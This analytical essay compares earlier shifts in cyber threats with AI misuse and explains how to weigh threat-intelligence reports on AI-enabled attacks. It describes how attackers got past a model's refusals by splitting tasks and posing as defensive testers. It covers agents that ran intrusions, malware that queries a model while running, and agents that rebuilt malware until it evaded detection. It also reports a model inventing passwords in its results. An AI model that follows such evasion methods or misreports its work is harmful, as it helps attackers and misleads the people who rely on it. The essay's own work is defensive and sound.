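The idea of locking someone's files for money was old by 2013. In 1989 an extortionist mailed floppy disks to thousands of people and asked them to send $189 to a post-office box in Panama. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung explained how an attacker could encrypt files so that only the attacker's key could decrypt them. The unsolved problem was collecting the money from many strangers without getting caught.

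CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013. It arrived through email attachments and computers that criminals already controlled, encrypted the victim's files and demanded about $300 in bitcoin or prepaid vouchers. The US government issued a public alert two months later, on 5 November. US authorities said the program had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014.

The obvious sign was that people were locked out of their own files, and by then the damage was done. A fainter sign had appeared earlier, in January 2013, when Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* reported that Blackhole's author was buying exploits for a more expensive kit, which appeared to be contributing to a wave of online extortion. A reader who tracked what criminals were investing in could have guessed that extortion had started to pay well.

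Cryptocurrency mattered most to ransomware once gangs turned to companies and hospitals, because nobody can pay a million dollars in vouchers. It mattered less when the targets were households, since vouchers were enough to collect $300 and CryptoLocker accepted them. The case is closest to wider access, although the criminals already had the skill and staff and lacked a means of payment.

### The leaked exploits of 2017

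On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in the file-sharing component of Windows. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of NSA tools, including EternalBlue, an exploit for that flaw. The WannaCry worm struck on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June, and both used EternalBlue to spread. Defenders had 59 days to install the fix before WannaCry struck, including 28 days after the leak.

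Warnings appeared between the leak and WannaCry. Within about ten days of the leak, researchers scanning the internet found tens of thousands of machines carrying DoublePulsar, a hidden entry point from the same collection. Other criminals were quietly using EternalBlue to install cryptocurrency-mining software, but researchers noticed this only when they investigated after WannaCry. WannaCry was obvious because it locked computers in English hospitals and in about 150 countries within a day or so.

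Attacks normally jump after a vulnerability is disclosed. *Security* (2018) cites Bilge and colleagues, who measured a roughly 100,000-fold rise in the volume of attacks using zero-days after their public disclosure. The volume rises because many more people have the exploit, not because the exploit itself has improved.

WannaCry and NotPetya may belong in different classes. The United States and Britain attributed WannaCry to North Korea, and the leak probably gave its makers a better exploit than they could have built, so it fits the wider access class. The two governments attributed NotPetya to Russian military intelligence, which had skilled developers of its own. NotPetya also entered through a compromised update to Ukrainian accounting software and stole passwords to reach machines patched against the exploit. The leak may have saved its makers only some work, so its class is better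 left unresolved.

### Automated flaw-finding

Fuzzing means feeding a program random or malformed input until it crashes, since a crash often points to a flaw. Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin began doing this in 1988. They crashed or froze at least a quarter of the standard utilities on each version of Unix they tried. The method kept improving, and in August 2016 DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines found flaws, wrote exploits and repaired their own software without human help.

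No wave of machine-made attacks followed DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, though it had looked like a turning point. Mayhem, the winning machine, then competed against human teams and finished last. WannaCry and NotPetya, the most damaging worms of the following year, relied on an exploit that people had written.

Part of the reason is that the machines competed on a greatly simplified operating system built for the event. Turning a crash into a working exploit on a well-protected computer also takes much more work. The software industry adopted fuzzing on a large scale too, and Google began fuzzing open-source projects continuously in December 2016, so many of the flaws went to people who fixed them. But the main reason is probably that criminals already had enough flaws. The operators of a kit that earned money for almost two years with the same few exploits would have gained little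 from a machine that found hundreds more. They were limited by other problems, such as getting victims to a malicious page or turning infected machines into money.

### Which signs came early

| Case | What changed | First observable sign | When defenders recognised it | Delay | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Intrusion spread over a network by itself | Overloaded machines | The same night | Under 10 hours | New attack |
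| Metasploit, 2003 | Packaging of exploits in a free tool | The public release | Open dispute by January 2005 | About 15 months | Unresolved, perhaps an efficiency gain |
| Exploit kits, 2006 | Packaging of exploits for sale or rent | Kits on criminal markets | Mid-2007 | About a year | Wider access |
| Stuxnet, in circulation by 2007 | Software sabotaged industrial machinery | An unrecognised sample, November 2007 | September 2010 | 34 months | New attack |
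| CryptoLocker, 2013 | A practical way to collect ransoms | Locked files | Official alert, November 2013 | Two months | Wider access |
| WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 | Leak of a government exploit | The fix in March, then the leak in April | At the leak | Warning came 28 days before WannaCry | Wider access for WannaCry, unresolved for NotPetya |
| Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Machines found and exploited flaws unaided | The public contest | At once | None | At most an efficiency gain in the short term |

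In four of the seven cases, the decisive change was packaging, a leak or a way to get paid. Only the Morris worm and Stuxnet did something nobody was known to have done before, and the worm mostly combined familiar parts. Seven cases are too few for a reliable proportion, and these are remembered because they had large effects. Still, they are a strong argument against waiting for an unfamiliar technique as the warning sign.

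Most of the early signs were new supplies of attack tools, visible to anyone paying attention, such as a released tool, an advertised kit or a leaked exploit. The Cyber Grand Challenge produced an equally clear sign of supply, but little happened afterwards. Supply seems to matter most when attackers already want what is being supplied and know how to profit from it. EternalBlue met both conditions, because it gave access to a very common system and ransomware had become a business.

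Attackers exploit flaws with public exploit code nearly 15 times as much as flaws without it, according to Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*. Publication of the code probably explains some of the difference, but researchers also tend to write exploits for the popular software that attackers would have chosen anyway.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Much of what took years to arrive in the older cases is already in place for AI. Criminals have a way to collect ransoms and a market for stolen access. Agent frameworks package models into usable tools, and a model that takes instructions in ordinary language needs less packaging than exploit code did. A new AI capability could therefore go from demonstration to criminal use much faster than file-locking, which had its first major success 17 years after Young and Yung's paper.

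Models also improve faster than the tools in these cases did. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, beat the AISI range that the older GPT-5.6 Sol could not. If defenders took 34 months to understand a new capability, as they did with Stuxnet, attackers would have long since replaced the model that defenders were studying. In 2017, Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue used, but there is no direct equivalent for an open model that is good at finding flaws, because nobody can recall it.

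The lesson of the Cyber Grand Challenge may still hold in part. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. It finds that publishing a flaw can draw attackers in the short run, but that attackers can no longer use the flaws that companies find and fix first. The study also treats public exploit code as only loosely linked to actual exploitation, because attackers never use much of the published code and often rely on unpublished code. A record number of AI-found flaws is therefore weak evidence that attackers can do more.

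That reassurance covers only finding flaws, and AI agents do more. The machines of 2016 could not read a victim's contracts, write a convincing email or decide where to go next inside a company's network. If one of those tasks limits a criminal group, AI removes a constraint that fuzzing did not, and the quiet years after 2016 are a poor guide to AI's effects.

A company that hosts an AI model can sometimes see an attack while the attacker is still preparing it, at least until open models can do the same work. Defenders lacked this advantage in every earlier case. Nobody could watch Stuxnet's developers at work, and the first outsider to see CryptoLocker was probably a victim.

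## Reading threat-intelligence reports on AI misuse

Most people who have to judge AI misuse never see it directly. They depend on threat-intelligence reports, in which a company or agency describes attackers it has observed and their methods. Since early 2024, these reports have regularly included judgments about whether AI lets attackers do anything new. These judgments often seem to contradict each other, and Google appeared to reverse its own within three months. Readers can resolve much of the conflict if they know how investigators put the reports together and what each judgment measures.

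### How a report comes about

An AI developer typically starts an investigation when automated screening flags an account or another company passes on a tip. Investigators look for other accounts that belong to the same people, work out what those people were trying to do, close the accounts and warn the authorities. The company later publishes a selection of these cases. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so some of the activity was about nine months old when readers learned of it. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Claude Fable or the Mythos-class models. Readers can learn little from such cases about what attackers could do with the newest models.

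Each company also invents its own names for attackers and malware. Anthropic's "GTG-20006" is a Russian espionage operation that it links to the group others call Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had already described, in July 2026, the same method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi users under the name CaptiveCrunch. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls one malicious program PROMPTSTEAL, while Ukraine's computer emergency team calls it LAMEHUG. Someone who tallies AI-enabled attacks from several reports can easily count one campaign two or three times.

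Qualifying words also matter, because a hurried summary can drop them and turn a possibility or a boast into a fact. Anthropic wrote that one group's automated research yielded "more than a dozen possible zero day findings" in a month, which is a much weaker claim than a dozen working exploits. It also wrote that criminals who broke into an energy company "claimed" they could control car chargers in customers' homes.

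### The verdicts in order

When Microsoft and OpenAI published findings together in February 2024, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had not yet observed "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques resulting from AI. OpenAI said its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what public tools without AI could do. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (October 2024) still reported no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create new malware or attract large audiences.

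Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) reached much the same view. It described AI as "not yet the game-changer" that some people made it out to be, and Google saw no indications of attackers developing novel capabilities. Lazzaro (2025) carried the headline that Google's Gemini was helping hackers work faster but hadn't unlocked new attacks "yet".

Anthropic's assessment changed earlier, between March and August 2025. Its March report described a beginner who had built malware beyond their apparent skill, and suggested that AI might "flatten the learning curve" for such people. In August, Anthropic wrote that "agentic AI has been weaponized".

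In autumn 2025, three companies published apparently incompatible findings within six weeks. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, found that attackers were fitting AI into their existing routines "rather than building new workflows around AI". CyberScoop, a security news site, saw this as part of a long-running pattern in which AI improves established hacking methods but does not create new ones. On 5 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". About a week later, Anthropic reported what it believed to be the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

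The findings in Google's November 2025 report were less sweeping than its opening lines. Google listed five malicious programs with novel AI features and marked two of them "experimental". One of these, PROMPTFLUX, could not yet compromise a victim's network or device. Of the three already in use, one did not run on AI and only contained text meant to mislead AI-based security tools. Google also described a suspected Chinese attacker's use of Gemini as similar to its January findings, which it summed up as "productivity vs. novel capabilities". The company's blog announcement was more cautious than the full report, saying that attackers were "experimenting" with novel operations rather than "deploying" them (Google, 2025).

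The assessment then seemed to reverse. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had "not yet observed" government-backed hackers or propagandists achieving "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". The same month, OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that attackers typically combined AI with "more traditional tools" such as websites and social media accounts.

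In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit "that we believe was developed with AI". According to CyberInsider, Google's September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, described a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. Anthropic used the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" that same month. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that all threat actors now use AI "in some capacity".

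In a November 2026 title, Google Threat Intelligence Group described agentic activity as crossing "a significant threshold", which concerned autonomy. *Google* (Mancini, 2026), a news story for The Hill, reported that Google's analysts judged the threat to have reached "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that one framework had exploited already-patched flaws without human input. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) described attackers using such frameworks to speed up multi-step intrusions.

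Hultquist added that the attacks took advantage of unfixed problems "with much greater speed and scale" and did not rely on "groundbreaking methods". By the definitions used here, the chief analyst of the group that announced the threshold was describing an efficiency gain. The word "threshold" does not establish that the incidents behind the announcement included new capabilities, though they may have, for instance if the operators could never have written the exploits themselves.

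### Novel compared with what?

Several of these verdicts can all be true because their authors compared different things.

| Verdict | What the authors compared | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2024: limited, incremental help | Its model with public tools that use no AI | What other developers' models added |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025: novel malware | The design of malicious programs with earlier designs | Whether the programs achieved more |
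| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026: no breakthrough | The whole threat landscape before and after | Whether some attackers gained new abilities |
| Anthropic, September 2026: sophisticated attackers no longer needed | Small operators with the teams such campaigns needed a year earlier | What each operator could have done alone |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026: threshold crossed | How much of an attack AI runs now and ran before | Whether the results were out of people's reach |

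PROMPTSTEAL shows that malware can have a new design without having a new capability. Google attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, which used it against Ukraine. The program used a language model to write short Windows commands and then ran them. Google had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation. But the commands gathered information about the computer and copied documents from ordinary folders, which spyware has done for decades with commands written by its authors.

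The February 2026 verdict has the opposite weakness, because its standard is whether events "fundamentally alter the threat landscape", and very few do. The hypothetical gang that used AI to blackmail thirty law firms would not meet that standard, and perhaps several hundred such gangs would not either. An analyst who applies it will find nothing for a long time and may then find many changes at once. The November 2025 standard, a feature never seen before in a program, is so low that something will meet it in most quarters. Google's apparent reversal between the two reports therefore reflects a change of standard at least as much as a change in attackers' behavior.

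Anthropic's September comparison comes closest to the definition of wider access because it is based on what a campaign would once have required, but each case still needs checking. For example, one group in the report included two computing students, but it was not made up only of beginners, since one of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

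### Chosen cases and blind spots

Anthropic says the cases it reports "aren't typical misuse". They are the most notable and novel activity it found, from suspected state spies to a network of fake dating apps. Readers therefore can't tell from such a report what share of attackers use agents, or whether that share is rising. A report with more alarming cases than the last may cover a longer period or come from a larger team of investigators.

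Choosing striking cases makes misuse look more advanced than it usually is, but gaps in what a company can see make it look less advanced. In October 2025 OpenAI announced its report by saying that attackers did "not gain novel offensive capability from our models". That statement covers only OpenAI's own models, and the same report described a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) had already cautioned that "AI is only one part of the overall ecosystem".

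Reports also exclude whole classes of attacker, sometimes in a few words. Google's reassuring sentence of February 2026 covered propagandists and "APT actors" (persistent, well-resourced groups that mostly work for governments), but not ordinary criminals. Three months later, Google caught criminals with an AI-developed zero-day, the first it had found in any attacker's hands.

The value of the statement "We have seen no evidence" depends on how likely the author was to see the misuse if it existed. In the same February report, Google discussed criminals' interest in AI agents and a tool advertised underground, and wrote that it had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild". Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a largely autonomous espionage campaign. Both companies may have been accurate, because the campaign ran on Anthropic's model and Google was writing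 about what its own analysts had found. But someone who read only Google's report might have concluded that nobody was using agents in attacks.

When a report covers only a few cases, its failure to mention new capabilities is even weaker evidence that there are none. OpenAI's June 2025 report contained ten case studies. Suppose that one misuse operation in twenty involves a new capability, and that a company publishes ten operations at random. The chance that none of the ten involves a new capability is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Companies do not choose at random, and investigators would surely report a new capability if they recognised one, but recognising one is difficult because they seldom know what the attacker could do before using AI.

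Investigators can also identify some AI-made tools more easily than others. Google recognised the zero-day exploit of May 2026 partly by its tidy, textbook-like layout, its many explanatory comments, and a severity score that the model had made up. An attacker who deletes the comments and the invented score leaves fewer clues. Hultquist, quoted in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), said that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI "there are probably many more". That is a reasonable inference from how Google caught this one, but nobody has counted the others.

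### Probability and confidence

In government assessments, probability words have fixed meanings. British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" in which "almost certain" means roughly 95 percent or more, "highly likely" 80 to 90, "likely" 55 to 75, "realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50, "unlikely" 25 to 35, "highly unlikely" 10 to 20 and "remote chance" 5 or less. The gaps between the ranges are meant to prevent arguments over a single percentage point.

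The NCSC used these terms in both of its main forecasts about AI. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years, mostly by improving existing methods. It also rated the expected uplift for each kind of attacker, and gave its highest rating to the least skilled, for deceiving people, with the note "from low base". The same report therefore forecast both an improvement in existing methods and a large gain for beginners, and news stories that quoted only one of these could have given opposite impressions.

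In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between one in four and about one in three, which is higher than the word suggests in everyday English. A company that would suffer badly from such an attack should have prepared for it on those odds. A single such attack in 2026 would not show that the NCSC had been wrong, because events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often. In the same assessment, the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not keep up. That phrase stands for a higher probability than "unlikely", though it sounds weaker to many people.

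By convention, "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence describes how good the evidence behind a judgement is, while the probability word describes how likely the event is. For example, someone can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Companies use these terms more loosely, and many of their reports use "likely" and "we assess" without saying what range they mean. Readers shouldn't convert a company's "likely" into the British percentages unless the company says it follows them.

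### Grading effect instead of novelty

People who study covert propaganda have a convention that avoids the argument about novelty altogether. In 2020 the researcher Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI, proposed the Breakout Scale in a paper for the Brookings Institution. It grades an influence operation by how far its material travels:

1. It stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its original community.
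3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream news media repeat it.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

OpenAI applied the scale in May 2024 to five operations that had used its models, and none scored higher than 2. An operation that fills a thousand fake accounts with fluent AI-written posts scores 1 if only those accounts read them, while one crude forgery could score 6 if a minister feels obliged to answer it. Because the score doesn't depend on whether anyone used AI, the scale can't measure uplift on its own, but it is very good at keeping readers from mistaking an impressive method for an impressive result.

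Google's reports contain a similar distinction, though without numbers, between propagandists' methods and their visible effect on an audience. In February and again in May 2026, Google observed propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using Gemini to help with articles and other material, but had not found that material in circulation. In May it added that the propagandists seemed to be getting better at building their own tools.

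A low grade can rise later, for example if a newspaper picks up a forgery that went unread for a month. The grade also depends on somebody noticing the spread, which is easier for public posts than for private messages. There is no equally well-known scale for the effects of cyberattacks. Google's stages measure how much of the work AI does, so an attack could reach Stage 5 without stealing anything. A reader can note each attack's effect separately, such as records taken, days of disruption or money paid.

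### What the authors stand to gain

An AI developer has a reason to reassure readers, since customers and regulators may blame its product for attacks, while a company that sells security has a reason to alarm them. Google develops AI and sells security, so it has both incentives. On 16 November 2026, the day it published its threshold report, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presented its product Google AI Threat Defense as the response. According to Mancini, Google declared in the accompanying statement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and asked readers to imagine a hacker who never eats, sleeps or gets tired. The same statement included Hultquist's remark about familiar methods.

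Developers have mixed motives for reporting misuse. A report shows that the developer is vigilant, and an account of how much a model helped a hacker also advertises how good the model is. Frightening cases lend some support to companies that argue for regulation of advanced AI, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models may be correct, but it protects the company's newest products. Agencies sell nothing, but they want organisations to install fixes and have little to lose by sounding urgent.

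None of this justifies dismissing a report, but statements that go against the author's own interests deserve extra weight. When Anthropic writes that its own model helped a single hacktivist run a campaign against several political parties, it admits that its safeguards failed for a time. Hultquist's comment that the methods are not groundbreaking gives a potential customer a reason to stick with ordinary patching. Google's statement in May that it did not believe attackers had used Gemini for the zero-day deserves less weight unless Google shows how it knows, because the embarrassment falls on some other developer.

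### A checklist, applied to one report

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 claim about an AI-developed zero-day is good to practise on because it is specific and Google gave reasons for it.

| Question | Answer for the May 2026 claim |
|---|---|
| What could the authors see? | The exploit code. Google did not cite the attackers' exchanges with a model. |
| Why did this case come to light? | Google found the exploit before the planned mass attack, and its style suggested AI. |
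| What is new, and compared with what? | It is the first such exploit that Google has identified, which need not make it the first in existence. |
| Who were the attackers before? | "Prominent" criminals working together. Their earlier ability to find zero-days is the missing fact. |
| How far did they get? | They had an exploit and a plan. Google "may have prevented its use". |
| How sure are the authors, and of what? | "High confidence" that AI supported both finding the flaw and turning it into an exploit. |
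| What is the best alternative without AI? | Google compares AI with automated scanners. A skilled human reviewer is the harder comparison. |
| Could anyone else check? | The software's maker could confirm the flaw. The role of AI rests on Google's analysis. |
| What does the author gain? | Google sells defences, and it does not believe its own model was involved. |

The comments, layout and invented score are good evidence that a model wrote the script. They are much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google's analysts have a separate argument that AI found it. The flaw was a logic mistake, an exception that the program's developer had wrongly trusted, and they consider language models good at spotting such mistakes and conventional scanners poor at it. That makes discovery by AI plausible, but people also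 find logic mistakes by reading code, and this software was open source.

The exploit also did less than readers might expect from the term "zero-day". It bypassed the second step of a login, such as a code sent to a phone, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Criminals can buy those, so the danger was real.

Most people read a shorter account of the finding. Fortune (2026) noted that Google had shared limited information about the attackers and the target, and quoted Hultquist as saying, "The era of AI-driven vulnerability and exploitation is already here." One exploit that Google may have stopped in time is not enough evidence for so broad a claim. A careful reader would record that criminals had a usable exploit for an unknown flaw, that AI very probably wrote the code and may have found the flaw, and that no victim is known. Whether this amounts to a new capability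 depends mostly on whether these criminals had ever found a zero-day by themselves.

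## Applying the definition to reported cases

Google has not said what the criminals in its zero-day case could do before they used AI, and most published cases leave out the same information. An analyst can still reach a provisional verdict on many of them, because the type of attacker suggests a rough baseline. For example, an intelligence service has programmers, money and patience, so its baseline is higher than that of a lone activist working in their spare time. Better information about an attacker's past could overturn any of these verdicts.

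### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in "a small number of cases".

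People chose the targets and built an agent framework around Claude Code. They got past the model's refusals by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and presenting it as defensive testing. Claude then examined the targets' systems, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Claude sometimes reported passwords it had invented or presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its results.

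Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. That percentage does not measure how difficult each part of the work was. If an agent sends a thousand routine queries and a person then decides which server is worth the risk of discovery, the agent has done nearly all the work, but the attack's success may still have depended on the person's decision.

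Outside specialists doubted the account. In Dan Goodin's Ars Technica article *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security researcher Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Critics compared AI with Metasploit, which helped hackers without making them much more capable. They also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file traces that let other defenders search for the same intruder.

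Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". Its September 2026 report lists indicators for several other operations, which addresses the critics' complaint for those operations but not for this one. The 2025 account is easier to believe now that Google and CrowdStrike have described other groups in which people set the goals and agents carry out the steps, but those descriptions don't confirm the percentages.

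Even if every detail of Anthropic's account is right, this was an efficiency gain. A state-sponsored group could have attacked the same thirty targets by using more people or taking longer. Anthropic reports no break-in that succeeded only because of the speed. Its best argument for a new capability is that no human team could match the rate of requests, but ordinary scanning software has been faster than human typing for decades.

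### Malware that consults a model while running

Most malicious programs follow instructions written in advance. Since 2025, several have instead obtained instructions from a language model during the attack, a development that Google called "still nascent" when it reported the first of them. PROMPTSTEAL, the Russian program used against Ukraine, is easy to classify because its developers could have written the commands themselves, so the model brought at most an efficiency gain.

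PROMPTSPY is a spying program for Android phones that the security company ESET first identified and Google Threat Intelligence Group examined further in May 2026. The program sends a description of what is on the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models, which returns the place to tap or swipe. ESET's early findings covered one use of this, keeping the program open. Google found that a separate part of the program supplies the model's goal, so the developers probably meant to use it for other tasks as well.

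Malware could already tap buttons by itself, but its developers had to anticipate the layout of each screen. A model can read unfamiliar layouts, which saves a lot of programming and might let PROMPTSPY work on phones where it would otherwise have failed. It is unknown whether this has happened. Google did not say how many victims there were, and it found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

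HONESTCUE, which Google has described as an experiment, requests code from Gemini that helps it avoid detection. Attackers can get much of the same benefit by using a model before an attack. Two other programs, both used against Ukrainian organisations, contain a lot of pointless AI-written code as camouflage. One checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. Neither needs a model once it is running, which is an advantage because a company that hosts a model can cut off malware that depends on it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with PROMPTSPY, although the program's operators can replace its access keys remotely.

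Brundage and colleagues imagined malware that made its own decisions inside a network with no outside connection. Such malware would be a stronger candidate for a new attack. The programs found so far can't do this because they reach their models over the internet. They would need a capable model small enough to carry, or one already installed on the victim's machines.

### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

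Google attributed this exploit to AI because of its style and the kind of flaw it used. The style was easy to recognise because the criminals had left in the model's comments and its invented severity score. They may have done this out of haste rather than inexperience. Google called them prominent, and competent programmers also leave generated comments in their code when they are in a hurry.

Even if AI did find the flaw, the criminals could have read the public code themselves or bought an exploit, as the Blackhole kit's creator was doing in 2013. This exploit was probably worth less than most zero-days because it required a valid login. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that the best models still struggled with complicated authorisation systems in large companies, but this flaw was simpler.

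If the group had the money and contacts to buy something similar, AI gave it an efficiency gain. If it had neither, and none of its members could have found the flaw, the case counts as wider access. We can't tell which it was without the group's earlier record. There is also no known victim, so there is no result to measure.

### A spy service, a student group and a lone activist

Three operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report are useful to compare because the attackers had very different resources but all used Anthropic's models. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked the models to do, which is better evidence than the style of their code, but outsiders mostly have to rely on its account of what happened.

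GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation, was the best-resourced of these operations. It targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or with military drones. Anthropic found that the group's AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware. If they had, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. In one intrusion, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

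Russian intelligence had programmers who could rewrite malware by hand, and espionage groups have always replaced their tools after detection. Using AI for this was therefore an efficiency gain, but possibly a very damaging one. A defender who recognises a piece of malware normally gains some time while the attacker builds another. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", a capable attacker can now close that gap faster than defenders can open it. It does not say how long a rebuild took or how often the new version got through. If a rebuild took an hour and the new version nearly always got through, products that rely on recognising known malware have lost most of their value against this group, however the case is classified.

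GTG-10007, the group in Hunan that included two undergraduates, is harder to classify. It targeted about fifty organisations, and its agents searched for software flaws even while its members were away. Its work on network equipment produced a dozen or more possible zero-days in a month. In separate work, the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. It also had working exploits for several families of network and security equipment.

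Talented students do find zero-days without AI, and one of these two had worked at a security company. But a small group without AI is much less likely to have been able to keep this research going around the clock while also breaking into companies, developing malware and running thirteen agents that collected foreign military and government documents. That would have taken something like a company's staff. This is probably a case of wider access, in which AI supplied the labour the group lacked. This conclusion would be weaker if the group turned out to be large or to have professional researchers behind it.

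The effect on foreign governments is also uncertain. Anthropic saw the group try to exploit equipment belonging to several of them, and the group obtained citizens' records from an agency in Southeast Asia. But the operators did all their own hands-on work against victims in China. A stock of exploits is a capability in the ordinary sense, but an analyst who judges by results has to give most weight to the break-ins.

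GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and it worked on at least four sites. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The stolen material included about 140,000 records from a campaign-management service, some of which gave people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine for finding people connected with the targeted movement, filled it with tens of millions of rows from these and older breaches, and published it on the dark web.

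The previously unknown WordPress flaw is weak evidence of a new capability by itself. Lone activists found such flaws before AI could help them. The hacker known as Phineas Fisher broke into the Italian spyware company Hacking Team in 2015 and, in a published account, described working alone with a self-made zero-day exploit. That attack had one target and took a great deal of preparation. The 2026 activist attacked 42 targets in a month-long campaign, using stolen access to AI services, and produced software that would normally take a small team to build.

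One determined person might have done all this over several years, but by then the parties' systems and some of the politics would have changed, so the result would have been different. Wider access is the best classification for this case. The evidence is weakest on the activist's earlier skill, because Anthropic presents the case as AI turning "low-level" activists into serious attackers but does not say what this person had done before.

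### Agent frameworks in live intrusions

The Chinese group of 2025 had to build its own agent framework, but by autumn 2026 an attacker could download one. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written partly by its incident responders at Mandiant, treats highly automated intrusions with such frameworks as a new problem for defenders. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, names two other frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, which Google observed in use against an American aerospace organisation and organisations in Asia.

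The fullest account concerns ARTEX, which a Chinese-linked espionage group ran with models from DeepSeek and another provider, according to the security company CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that one controlling server attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points, and the agents tried another route whenever one failed.

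CrowdStrike knows this because the server sometimes exposed its files, including transcripts of the agents' work. That is much better evidence than investigators usually get. Even so, Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that no government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings. The number of successful break-ins is also unclear. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations, while Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, cites press comments that about 70 percent of the targets, which would be about 140 organisations, showed confirmed or moderately convincing evidence of intrusion. The nine confirmed cases are the better starting point for estimating the damage.

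Trent also reports that the agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, against a human limit of around 40. By that measure, one operator with agents could issue as many commands as at least 37 people. But the methods were old. At a Greek government body, for example, the operator gave the agents a file from 2022 containing keys that the body had probably never changed. A state-linked group active since 2021 could have worked through the same list of targets with more staff or more time. On present evidence this is an efficiency gain, although CrowdStrike saw the group's range of targets grow when it began using AI.

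Kaspersky's account of a smaller campaign, also described by Zorz, shows how an agent fits into an otherwise ordinary intrusion. Chinese-speaking attackers broke into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing there for two weeks. After installing a framework called CyberStrikeAI, they reached the accounts that control the whole network in three or four days. The agent does not necessarily explain the whole difference in pace, since the attackers may have spent the two weeks on other victims.

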